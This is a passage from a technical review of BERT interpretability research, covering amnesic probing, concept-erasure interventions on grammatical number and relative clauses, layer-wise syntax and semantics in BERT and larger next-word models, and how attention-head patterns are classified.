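The clearest result is for coarse parts of speech. Targeted deletion lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random deletion, and accuracy recovered fully when the labels were given back to BERT. Accuracy fell most for function words. It dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". This makes sense because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun.

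Probes found phrase boundaries with over 83% accuracy, but erasing this information hardly affected BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it at an earlier layer. The dependency result is inconclusive because the procedure deleted so many directions that deleting as many at random was just as destructive.

### Is a more readable property a more important one?

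Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for prediction. For unmasked words, the rank correlation across the six properties was 0.085 (*p* = 0.87).

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The entity probe had the highest accuracy of the six, at 93.5%, but guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Ranking the probes by their lead over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 from the same published scores. That figure isn't reliable either, because ranking the properties by how much damage their removal did gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how many directions INLP deleted. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking properties by importance for this reason. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they show that a property can be easy to read at a layer that hardly needs it.

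The collateral damage from INLP is also a problem for the individual results. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. With INLP, random deletion hurt BERT more than targeted deletion for both dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so they couldn't attribute the damage to the loss of either property.

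They then tried mean projection, which needs only one round. For each label, it takes the average vector of the words with that label, subtracts the average of all other words, and deletes the resulting direction. For dependency labels, this removes 41 directions instead of several hundred. Accuracy on masked words fell from 57.0% to 44.6% after deletion for dependency labels, 34.2% for fine-grained parts of speech and 48.6% for coarse ones. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at 56.7% or more. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave slightly smaller drops.

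BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than originally estimated. Erasing dependency labels lowered performance by about 12 points instead of 52. But even a precise method may delete too much, because a probe can rely on features that only accompany a property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that it is difficult to train a classifier that avoids such features entirely.

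### Erasing a property at each layer

To find out which layers mattered, Elazar and colleagues erased a property at one layer and let the layers above run as usual. For masked words, erasing coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Entity types mattered most at layer 4, phrase starts at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6.

Layer 3 fits the claim that basic syntax comes early, but probes do best at other layers. For masked words, probes identify parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. In the other results, syntax doesn't come before semantics, since entity types matter at a lower layer than phrase boundaries.

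With unmasked words, however, erasing parts of speech and entity types did the most damage at layer 11, with losses of 41.0 and 31.1 points. The pipeline account, which also rests on probes of unmasked words, places parts of speech near the bottom, so the two methods disagree, though they may be measuring different things. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech at one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers recovered most of the information, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal. Erasing it at layer 11 leaves only one layer in which BERT can recover it. A small effect at a low layer may therefore mean that BERT can rebuild the property later, rather than that BERT doesn't use it there.

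Jiang fine-tuned other pre-trained models to track brackets or parity (whether a count is odd or even) and found a similar mismatch. Probes worked best several layers above the layer where deletion did the most damage.

### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Predicting a word can depend on many properties. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose the kind of agreement test that Goldberg used, because it depends on only one property, the number of the subject. To give "goes" a higher probability than "go" in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT needs the information that "boy" is singular.

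Probes could read a noun's grammatical number almost perfectly at every layer. The masked verb starts with no information about number, but probes read number from it increasingly well over roughly the first seven layers. Lasri and colleagues then used INLP to erase number from either the subject or the masked verb. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
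|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased from the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased from the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Random deletions lower performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and have almost no effect in higher layers. BERT thus depends on the subject's vector in the lower half of the network and on the verb's vector in the last few layers. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8 but say that their method can't identify the exact layers.

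Probes can't show at which layers BERT uses the subject's number. They detect it as well at layer 12 as at layer 2, although BERT no longer needs it at layer 12. They also can't show which encoding BERT uses. Lasri and colleagues found that deleting directions learned from verbs had no effect when they did it on subjects, and deleting directions learned from nouns had little effect on masked verbs. BERT evidently encodes number differently in subjects and masked verbs, even though a single probe can learn to detect it in both.

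BERT also passes number from the subject to the verb mostly indirectly. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention in all the heads of several neighbouring layers, a broader intervention than disabling single heads. Performance fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every token from doing so. The drop was largest when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Other words must therefore pick up the subject's number and pass it on.

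### Reversing a property instead of erasing it

Erasing a property can at best reduce BERT to guessing. Reversing it allows a stricter test, because BERT should then make a particular mistake. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used INLP to find *k* directions $b_j$ that encode number, measured a vector's coordinate $\lambda_j$ along each one, and changed the vector to

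$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j\, b_j$$

With α = 1 this erases grammatical number, and with α = 2 it flips the sign of each coordinate. Hao and Linzen got the strongest effects with eight directions and α = 5, which flips the signs and quadruples the magnitudes.

Reversing the vectors of all the words at layer 8 lowered BERT's share of correct verbs from 91.7% to 15.4%. Reversing only the subject's vector at that layer left 57.5% correct. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that neither the subject nor the masked verb is indispensable at layer 8, because several words carry the information by then.

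The spread depends on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular. Reversing its vector alone at any layer up to 6 made BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the verb should be singular, and changing the vector for "author" had no effect.

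### Relative clauses

Number is a property of single words, so we can learn little about sentence structure from these results. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested structure more directly in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause "the officers love" separates the subject from its verb. BERT has to recognise that "is" falls outside the clause and so agrees with "skater", not "officers".

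They used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They trained the probes only on past-tense sentences, to keep them from also learning grammatical number. They then masked "is" and moved its vector to the "inside" side. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, this should make it more likely to predict "are".

In BERT-base, the change worked as predicted only at layers 5 to 8. The probability of the wrong verb started at about 8% and rose by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Moving the vector further to the "outside" side lowered this probability by at most 2 points, because it was already low. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it fell by up to 16 points. Changing the vectors made no significant difference when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and random directions didn't produce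 the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on others, though less well, so BERT's encoding of clause boundaries is at least partly shared across kinds of relative clause.

The probes scored over 90% at every layer above the embeddings, so their accuracy did not distinguish the middle layers from the others. But layers 5 to 8 include layer 7, where Hewitt and Manning recovered parse trees best. In BERT-large, the effective layers were 12 to 17 of 24, which also include the best layers for parse trees. Interventions support the account that places this kind of syntax in the middle layers.

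### When an intervention has no effect

It is easier to show that BERT uses a property than that it doesn't. Hao and Linzen at first found no effect at layers 10 to 12 when they intervened on number using directions learned from subjects. When they learned the directions from main verbs instead, the intervention at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. The first result therefore did not show that BERT had stopped using number at that layer.

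All these methods also assume that the property is encoded linearly. BERT's layers are non-linear, so they might use information that linear probes can't detect and projections can't remove. This seems to matter little for some models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that models trained for translation and semantic parsing kept most of the syntax they used in a linear form. Non-linear erasure would be a more general test, but *LEACE* (2023) reports that one family of existing techniques often fails against kinds of non-linearity it wasn't built for.

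### Do syntax probes predict grammatical performance?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, as they should if probes measure how much syntax a model can use. The 32 models tested included several close relatives of BERT, such as ELECTRA, but not BERT itself.

They measured syntax with three probes, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and used the best layer of each model. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ slightly, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

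None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe explained about 5% of the differences between models (*p* = 0.12). None significantly predicted accuracy even on subject–verb agreement, which should depend on syntactic structure. Two of the probes did predict whether models matched words like "herself" to the right noun. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe for the meanings of individual words also predicted one of the grammar tests.

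Results for single sentences were no better. The structural probe succeeded on a pair if it found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of four difficult sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

This result undermines the use of probe scores to rank models by grammatical ability. It doesn't show that the models ignore syntactic structure, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any vectors, and two models could both rely on parse trees but differ in how easily a linear probe reads them.

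A model's vectors can also contain grammatical information that its word predictions don't fully reflect. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared a probe for grammaticality with the models' probabilities on pairs of sentences. The probe was up to 13.4% less accurate in small models, but the gap shrank with model size, and in some of the larger models the probe was up to 6.9% more accurate.

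## Is the order of layers particular to BERT?

Most of the layer results so far come from BERT or its close relatives. Most current language models predict the next word, and many are hundreds or thousands of times larger than BERT. Few studies have compared the two kinds directly. Of the studies reviewed by Graichen and colleagues, 59% tested only models that, like BERT, use context on both sides of a word, 28% only next-word models, and 13% both.

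### Filling a gap and predicting the next word

BERT's final vector at each position has to identify the word that belongs there, while a next-word model's has to identify the following word. In "Disney said it sold the studio", a next-word model uses the top vector for "the" to predict "studio". Its upper layers may drop information about "the" itself, whether syntactic or semantic, because the model has no further use for it.

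Another difference is that BERT's vector for a word can draw on the words after it, while each token in a next-word model like GPT-2 draws only on itself and the tokens to its left. In "The complex houses married soldiers", only the later words make clear that "houses" is a verb, and GPT-2's vector for "houses" can't draw on them at any layer. *Derivational Probing* focuses on BERT for this reason. It follows how the parse tree of a complete sentence forms from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 the structure also develops from word to word.

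To isolate the effect of the training task, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained models with the same design, data and starting parameters, each to fill gaps, predict the next word or translate. They estimated how much information each layer's vectors contained about the input token by taking 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorting the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and calculating how much knowing the cluster reduced the uncertainty about the token.

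In the next-word model, information about the current word declined with depth while information about the next word increased. In the gap-filling model, information about the current word declined at first but recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less information about the current word. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different random starting points.

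These measurements concern words, but Voita and colleagues connect them to a finding about syntax by Blevins and colleagues. In a model trained to predict the next word, probes for phrase labels grew more accurate up to a certain layer and then less accurate, while in a translation model their accuracy kept rising up to the top layer. The layer where probes recover syntax best can therefore depend on the training task, as Fayyaz and colleagues suspected when they compared BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA.

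### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, for the lemma and inflection of words. The lemma is the dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked". Inflection is the grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. The table shows the accuracy of their linear probes on English for seven of the models. BERT and DeBERTa use context on both sides of a word, and the other five predict the next word.

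| Model | Lemma: start | Lemma: middle | Lemma: three quarters up | Lemma: top | Inflection: start | Inflection: one quarter up | Inflection: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98.0 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 95.3 |
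| Gemma 2 2B | 94.4 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 | 91.5 | 97.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 96.2 |

In all seven models, the lemma is harder to read at the top layer than at the start, while inflection stays readable throughout. Instruction tuning makes little difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, for example, the top-layer scores are 78.3 for the lemma and 96.7 for inflection.

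The decline in lemma accuracy isn't always steady. Gemma 2 regains almost ten points between the middle layer and the layer three quarters of the way up. BERT's accuracy never recovers, although Voita and colleagues found a recovery in their gap-filling model. The methods may explain the disagreement, since a linear probe that must distinguish thousands of lemmas could miss information that clusters of frequent words reveal. DeBERTa-v3 has the lowest lemma score in the top layer. Like ELECTRA, it was trained to spot replaced words, so its last layer doesn't have to reproduce a particular word.

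Accuracy on inflection starts above 90% because a probe can often recognise the past tense from the word "walked" alone. Scores are nearly flat across layers, but the layers contribute unequally, and in most of these models the improvement from context comes early. Judging by the five depths that Li and Subramani report, BERT-base makes 86% of its improvement in the first quarter of its layers and Llama 3 8B makes 92%, while GPT-2 Small makes only 28%.

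Memorisation also accounts for much of the early scores. At the start of Llama 3 8B, the inflection probe was only 4.1 points more accurate on real labels than on random labels assigned to each word. By the top layer, the difference was 49.7 points. Accuracy on real labels rose by only five points between the two, so most of the change came from the random labels becoming harder to learn as word identity faded.

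None of this tests whether syntax comes before semantics. The versions of the paper that Li and Subramani posted from June to August 2025 covered only word identity and inflection. A later version, retitled *Echoes of BERT*, reported results for eight tasks. In both BERT and newer models, it placed parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in middle layers, and coreference and relations in late ones. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 returned to word identity and inflection and no longer mentioned this pipeline.

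The difference matters because other researchers cite the retitled version. Acevedo and colleagues list it among the studies behind the consensus that syntax comes before semantics, although their list also includes Niu and colleagues' critical reanalysis. The eight-task result may still be right even though the published abstract omits it, but researchers shouldn't cite the published paper as confirming the pipeline in 25 models.

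### Separating syntax from meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues tested the division between syntax and semantics in DeepSeek-V3, which predicts the next word and has 671 billion parameters, about 6,000 times as many as BERT-base. They compared whole sentences instead of training a probe for each linguistic label.

Acevedo and colleagues began with about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, covering 96 part-of-speech patterns. One was "We must carefully observe the rules". They call sentences with the same pattern but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars", its syntax twins. They also obtained an English paraphrase of each sentence, in this case "The rules must be followed with care", and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

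If one averages the vectors of many sentences with the same pattern, their differences in meaning should largely cancel out and leave what the pattern contributes. This average is the syntactic centroid $S_i$ of sentence *i*. The average of its six translations is the semantic centroid $T_i$, because the translations share a meaning but differ in words and grammar:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\gamma=1}^{6} t_i^{\gamma}$$

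Here $s_i^{\alpha}$ are the vectors of the *N* sentences that share the pattern of sentence *i*, and $t_i^{\gamma}$ are those of its translations. Neither average includes sentence *i* itself. Acevedo and colleagues project out the direction of $S_i$ to remove the syntactic part of the sentence's vector, and the direction of $T_i$ to remove the semantic part. The projection is the same as in amnesic probing, except that the direction comes from an average rather than a trained probe and differs between sentences.

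They needed a measure of how well the model's vectors reflect shared syntax or meaning. For shared syntax, they took each original sentence, found its nearest neighbour among the other originals, and checked how close the twins of those two sentences were to each other. They then did the same in the opposite direction:

$$\mathrm{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\, r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij} + \sum_{i,j:\, r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

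In this formula, *n* is the number of sentences, *A* is the set of originals and *B* is the set of twins. The rank $r^A_{ij}$ is 1 if sentence *j* is the nearest neighbour of sentence *i* in set *A*, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. With 2,000 unrelated pairs, the average rank would be about 1,000 and the similarity would be about 0. An average rank of 300 would give 1 − 2 × 300/2,000 = 0.7. The same formula measures shared meaning when *B* contains paraphrases instead of twins.

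When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by concatenating the vectors of its last six tokens, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged those vectors instead, which discards their order, it remained above 0.4. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer. Removing the matching centroid strongly reduced each kind of similarity, while removing a randomly chosen centroid generally reduced it less. At least part of both kinds of information is therefore linear, meaning that subtracting one direction per sentence removes it.

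These results seem to reverse what Tenney, Das and Pavlick found in BERT, where syntax was concentrated in a few layers and semantics was spread over nearly all of them, but the two studies measure different things. Similarity reflects everything present at a layer, including anything skip connections have carried up from lower layers, whereas the gains used to calculate the expected layer reflect only what each layer adds. Syntax that becomes available early and then persists would therefore give high similarity throughout the model but gains in only a few layers. In BERT, too, part of speech stays readable up to the last layer.

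The choice of tasks matters as well. Syntax twins share a sequence of parts of speech, which can mostly be guessed from the individual words, so their vectors may match before the model has used any context. Sentences with the same sequence can also differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify the verb. "I liked the twist in the plot" has the same sequence, but there the last three words modify the noun before them. However, Acevedo and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that each sequence nearly always corresponded to one structure.

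Paraphrases, in contrast, differ in wording and structure by design, so low similarity in the early layers is unsurprising. Matching paraphrases also requires the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas the semantic tasks for BERT tested single relations or names. The DeepSeek result supports the claim that sentence meaning becomes readable later than parts of speech, but not the claim that syntax is confined to the lower layers. It also places meaning mainly in the middle of the network rather than near the top.

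### Can one remove syntax without removing meaning?

Acevedo and colleagues also measured how removing each kind of centroid affected the other kind of similarity. Removing the semantic centroids hardly changed syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic centroids significantly reduced semantic similarity, especially in the central layers. The reduction was smaller than when they removed the semantic centroids. This makes sense, because the meaning of a sentence depends partly on which noun is the subject and which is the object.

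Two further tests gave a different result. The first measured how often a linear classifier identified a sentence's part-of-speech pattern. The second measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three candidates whose vectors were closest in direction to the sentence's own. The table gives the percentage correct at the best layer.

| Centroid removed | Pattern identified | Paraphrase found |
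|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Syntactic | 10 | 90 |
| Semantic | 85 | 66 |
| Syntactic, randomly chosen | 81 | 85 |
| Semantic, randomly chosen | 85 | 83 |

Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, although it had lowered scores on semantic similarity. This is perhaps because sentences with the same pattern but different meanings no longer looked alike, and so produced fewer false matches. The evidence that meaning depends on syntax more than the reverse therefore varies with the test. In both tests, however, one can remove much of the information about either and leave the other largely intact.

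The centroids capture only part of what the vectors contain, accounting for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector even in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues found qualitatively similar results in two smaller next-word models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, although in Gemma3 the semantic phase began earlier and was followed by a dip. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the profile. They didn't test a gap-filling model, so we can't tell how much of the contrast with BERT comes from the training task and how much from the method. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes this problem across research on layers, where studies may measure a probe's target, the similarity of two layers, a block of layers or a geometric property.

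### Stages in next-word models

Another approach is to test how each layer affects the model's own predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged accuracy, but changing the middle layers did little harm, and swapping them did less than deleting them.

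From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. The early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about halfway up, the model turns these features into candidates for the next word.
4. The last layers sharpen the choice, partly by suppressing information that is no longer useful.

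The boundaries are fuzzy, and more than one stage can be under way at the same layer.

This scheme resembles the BERT pipeline less than it may seem to. Lad and colleagues write that features shift from syntactic to semantic during the second stage, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it themselves. Their swapping experiment is also hard to reconcile with a strict pipeline, because if each layer needed the finished output of the one below, running layer 11 before layer 10 should cause serious errors. A model with a looser order, in which syntax generally becomes available several layers before meaning, could tolerate such swaps. Average accuracy may also hide damage to syntax, since many next words are easy to predict without fully analyzing the sentence.

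They found that heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. If later layers draw on more distant words, coreference and other tasks that depend on those words would become solvable from later layers even if no layer specialised in semantics.

The last two stages would also explain why meaning is often clearest below the top layer. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) summarise several relevant comparisons in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. Skean and colleagues (2025) studied next-word models, bidirectional models and state-space models, which pass information along a text without attention. They found that the training objective determines whether the most useful representations are concentrated in the middle layers or spread more evenly. Their benchmarks tested the overall usefulness of text representations,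 so the result doesn't separate syntax from semantics.

Two other studies concern ambiguous words. Liu and colleagues (2024, not the team that probed BERT's layers in 2019) found that word meaning in Llama 2 was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas later layers are typically more informative in models like BERT. Scott and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors of a word used in two senses in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The vectors differed most in the middle layers and became more alike again near the top, even though the models' predictions for the two senses still differed.

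Syntax may come early in these models too. Li and Subramani cite He and colleagues (2024), who found syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers but had more difficulty detecting features on the border between syntax and semantics.

### Other languages

There is less evidence from other languages, and much of it comes from models with BERT's design. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT, which is trained on many languages, using four tasks and six datasets. Both models roughly followed the pipeline order. The most informative layers were consistently lower in multilingual BERT than in models trained on one language, so the position of a task depends on the training data as well as the task. A closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging showed that the order was less neat than it appeared in the averages.

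Li and Subramani extended their comparison to Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish. They included Goldfish, a set of small next-word models that share a design and training procedure but were each trained on 200 million tokens of a single language. Comparing these models avoids several of the differences that complicated Kunz and Kuhlmann's comparison of seven BERT models. The general pattern held in all six languages, with word identity easiest to read in the early layers and inflection readable throughout.

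The size of the effect varied widely between languages, however. In Turkish, the accuracy of linear probes for the lemma dropped from 95% to 25% between the first and last layers, while in Russian it fell only to between 60% and 80%. Turkish also had the lowest inflection scores, at 85% to 92%. Li and Subramani attribute this to its grammar, which joins several suffixes to a word. But grammar may not be the whole explanation, because Russian is also rich in inflection and the probes were trained on sentences from a different annotated collection for each language.

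## Why was it concluded that most attention heads carry little linguistic information?

Kovaleva and colleagues based their view of BERT's heads on attention maps from BERT-base models they had fine-tuned separately on seven GLUE tasks. They thought only one of the five patterns in these maps was likely to carry linguistic information, so their argument depends on how common that pattern is and on whether the shape of a map shows what a head does.

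### The five patterns

Take an input made of two short sentences, "dogs chase cats" and "cats run". With the special tokens it has eight tokens: CLS, dogs, chase, cats, SEP, cats, run, SEP. In its attention map, each row belongs to a token that the head is updating, and each column to a token that it can draw on. In idealised form, the five patterns would look like this:

| Pattern | Weights when updating "chase" | Weights when updating "run" | Shape of the whole map |
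|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | nearly all on SEP | nearly all on SEP | one or two dark columns |
| Diagonal | nearly all on "dogs", the previous token | nearly all on "cats", the previous token | a stripe parallel to the diagonal |
| Vertical plus diagonal | split between "dogs" and SEP | split between "cats" and SEP | a column and a stripe |
| Block | even over the first sentence | even over the second sentence | two squares |
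| Heterogeneous | for example, mostly on "dogs" and "cats" | for example, on both occurrences of "cats" | no fixed shape, varies with the input |

Kovaleva and colleagues attribute diagonal maps to pre-training, since neighbouring words help BERT fill gaps. They think attention to special tokens helps BERT reason across two sentences. They hypothesise that heterogeneous maps, a class containing every map that doesn't fit the other four, are more likely to capture the linguistic features that a model needs to understand language. In a caption, they add that block maps might encode syntax and semantics too, but their estimate counts only heterogeneous maps.

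### From 400 labelled maps to a percentage

They fed random examples from the tasks into the matching fine-tuned models and sorted about 400 of the resulting maps by hand. Vertical maps made up 30% of this sample. They then trained a convolutional image classifier to assign maps to the five classes. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps, and they applied it to up to 1,000 examples from each task's validation set.

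The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, which uses Quora questions. Kovaleva and colleagues call this an upper bound on the proportion of heads that could capture structure beyond adjacency and separator tokens.

Rogers and colleagues based their claim about "most" heads on this bound, reasoning that "less than 50%" of heads show the heterogeneous pattern. But on QQP, most maps were heterogeneous, the class that might be linguistic, so the claim doesn't follow even if one accepts the rest of the argument.

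In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the classification on five of the tasks, using the original classifier and newly fine-tuned models. The table gives their percentages, with the two diagonal classes added together.

| Task | Heterogeneous | Diagonal, with or without vertical | Vertical only | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 45.1 | 22.6 | 27.9 | 4.5 |
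| MRPC (paraphrases) | 39.8 | 25.1 | 31.8 | 3.4 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 45.1 | 22.6 | 27.9 | 4.7 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 37.8 | 6.1 | 17.6 | 38.5 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 50.4 | 10.0 | 35.5 | 4.0 |

The heterogeneous share is below half on four tasks and just above half on STS-B. On MRPC it is almost eight points higher than in the original study, so differences of this size can come from the fine-tuning run or the choice of examples. The rows for RTE and QNLI are identical except for the block column, which may be a copying error. Sun and Marasović lacked the computing power to include QQP and MNLI, so they didn't recheck the task with the highest share.

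The block figure for SST-2 is odd, because the block pattern is supposed to separate two sentences and each SST-2 input is a single text. Perhaps a head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole input produces one large square, which the classifier labels as a block. Because the classifier sorts heads by shape, the same label can mean different things in different tasks.

### Can a diagonal head track syntax?

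The heterogeneous share is an upper bound only if the other map shapes contain no linguistic information. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this for vertical maps, where a dark column might fall on a linguistically important word instead of a special token. They measured how much weight each head gave to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words. Some heads attended to nouns and direct objects more than they had before fine-tuning, and on QNLI some attended more to negation. But these weights were negligible compared with those on CLS and SEP, so the columns come almost entirely from special tokens.

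Kovaleva and colleagues also searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects or pronouns to nouns, but the candidates they found had diagonal attention maps. They explain that related words in English are often neighbours, so it is hard to tell a head that tracks subjects from one that always attends to the previous word. They suggest that languages with freer word order, or with the verb at the end, might show more varied patterns.

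*A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* reports that 74.2% of the dependencies in its English data link adjacent words. The share was 48.9% in Hewitt and Manning's test, which used another kind of annotation. At either rate, a head with a perfectly diagonal attention map would connect many words to their grammatical partners.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, measured this overlap directly. For each possible role of a head, they defined the set *S* of tokens to which a head with that role should attend. For the syntactic role these are the words grammatically related to the current word, and for the local role the tokens within about two positions of it. Because the attention weights for a token *i* add up to 1, their score simplifies to

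$$\beta = \frac{n}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens in the input and |*S*| the number in the set. Even attention gives a score of 1. In an input of 20 tokens, a head that gives two related words 30% of its weight between them scores 20/2 × 0.3 = 3. Pande and colleagues assigned a role to a head if a significance test over 1,000 inputs showed that its mean score was above 3, and one head could have several roles.

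In BERT models pre-trained for the study and fine-tuned on four GLUE tasks, an average of 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local, with the share ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. Only 9.4% of heads had no role.

This shows that one can't discard diagonal maps as free of syntax, so the heterogeneous share is not a true upper bound. If every map with a diagonal counted as possibly linguistic, the shares in Sun and Marasović's table would rise to between 60% and 68% on four tasks and to 44% on SST-2. The overlapping heads may still not respond to syntax, because a head that always attended to the neighbouring words would often pass both tests. Only a comparison with a purely positional rule can distinguish such a head from one that responds to syntax.

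The heterogeneous class may also include maps with little linguistic content. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the models for STS-B and RTE relied on the same two heads, which gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. The shape of such a map varies with the input, but the head is mostly matching identical words.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) describes the share of heads with heterogeneous attention maps as only a "crude upper bound". The study identified the heads that survived pruning, the removal of less important parts of the model, in all five fine-tuning runs. Surviving every run had almost no correlation (0.015) with having heterogeneous maps. This suggests that either the fine-tuning tasks need little linguistic information or heterogeneous maps are a poor indicator of which heads carry it.

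### Maps, heads and fine-tuned models

The claim about heads rests on a classifier that labels individual attention maps. If 45% of the maps are heterogeneous, 65 of the 144 heads might always produce such maps, or every head might produce them for 45% of inputs. In the second case, it would be misleading to say that most heads encode nothing linguistic.

Evidence is mixed on how much a head's attention pattern varies between inputs. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large by how far away they attend and how much weight they give to special tokens and punctuation. They report that heads keep a consistent pattern across inputs, but they averaged each head's features over 1,000 inputs before grouping them, which hides the variation between inputs. Pande and colleagues found that a single head's scores could vary widely from sentence to sentence.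 Some heads had a high average only because of a few sentences with extreme scores.

Five classes may also be too few. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) finds square structures that reappear at different sizes in different heads, and argues for a more detailed taxonomy.

The original study used fine-tuned models, but the proportions it found probably also hold approximately for pre-trained BERT. Prasanna and colleagues sorted attention maps from both pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT into the same five classes and found that the proportions did not differ considerably between the two.

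### Two heads for semantic frames

Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that track specific semantic relations, this time in pre-trained BERT. They used FrameNet, a database of sentences in which linguists have marked the participants in a situation, called a frame. The verb "sell", for example, evokes a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. Each sentence has annotations for only one frame.

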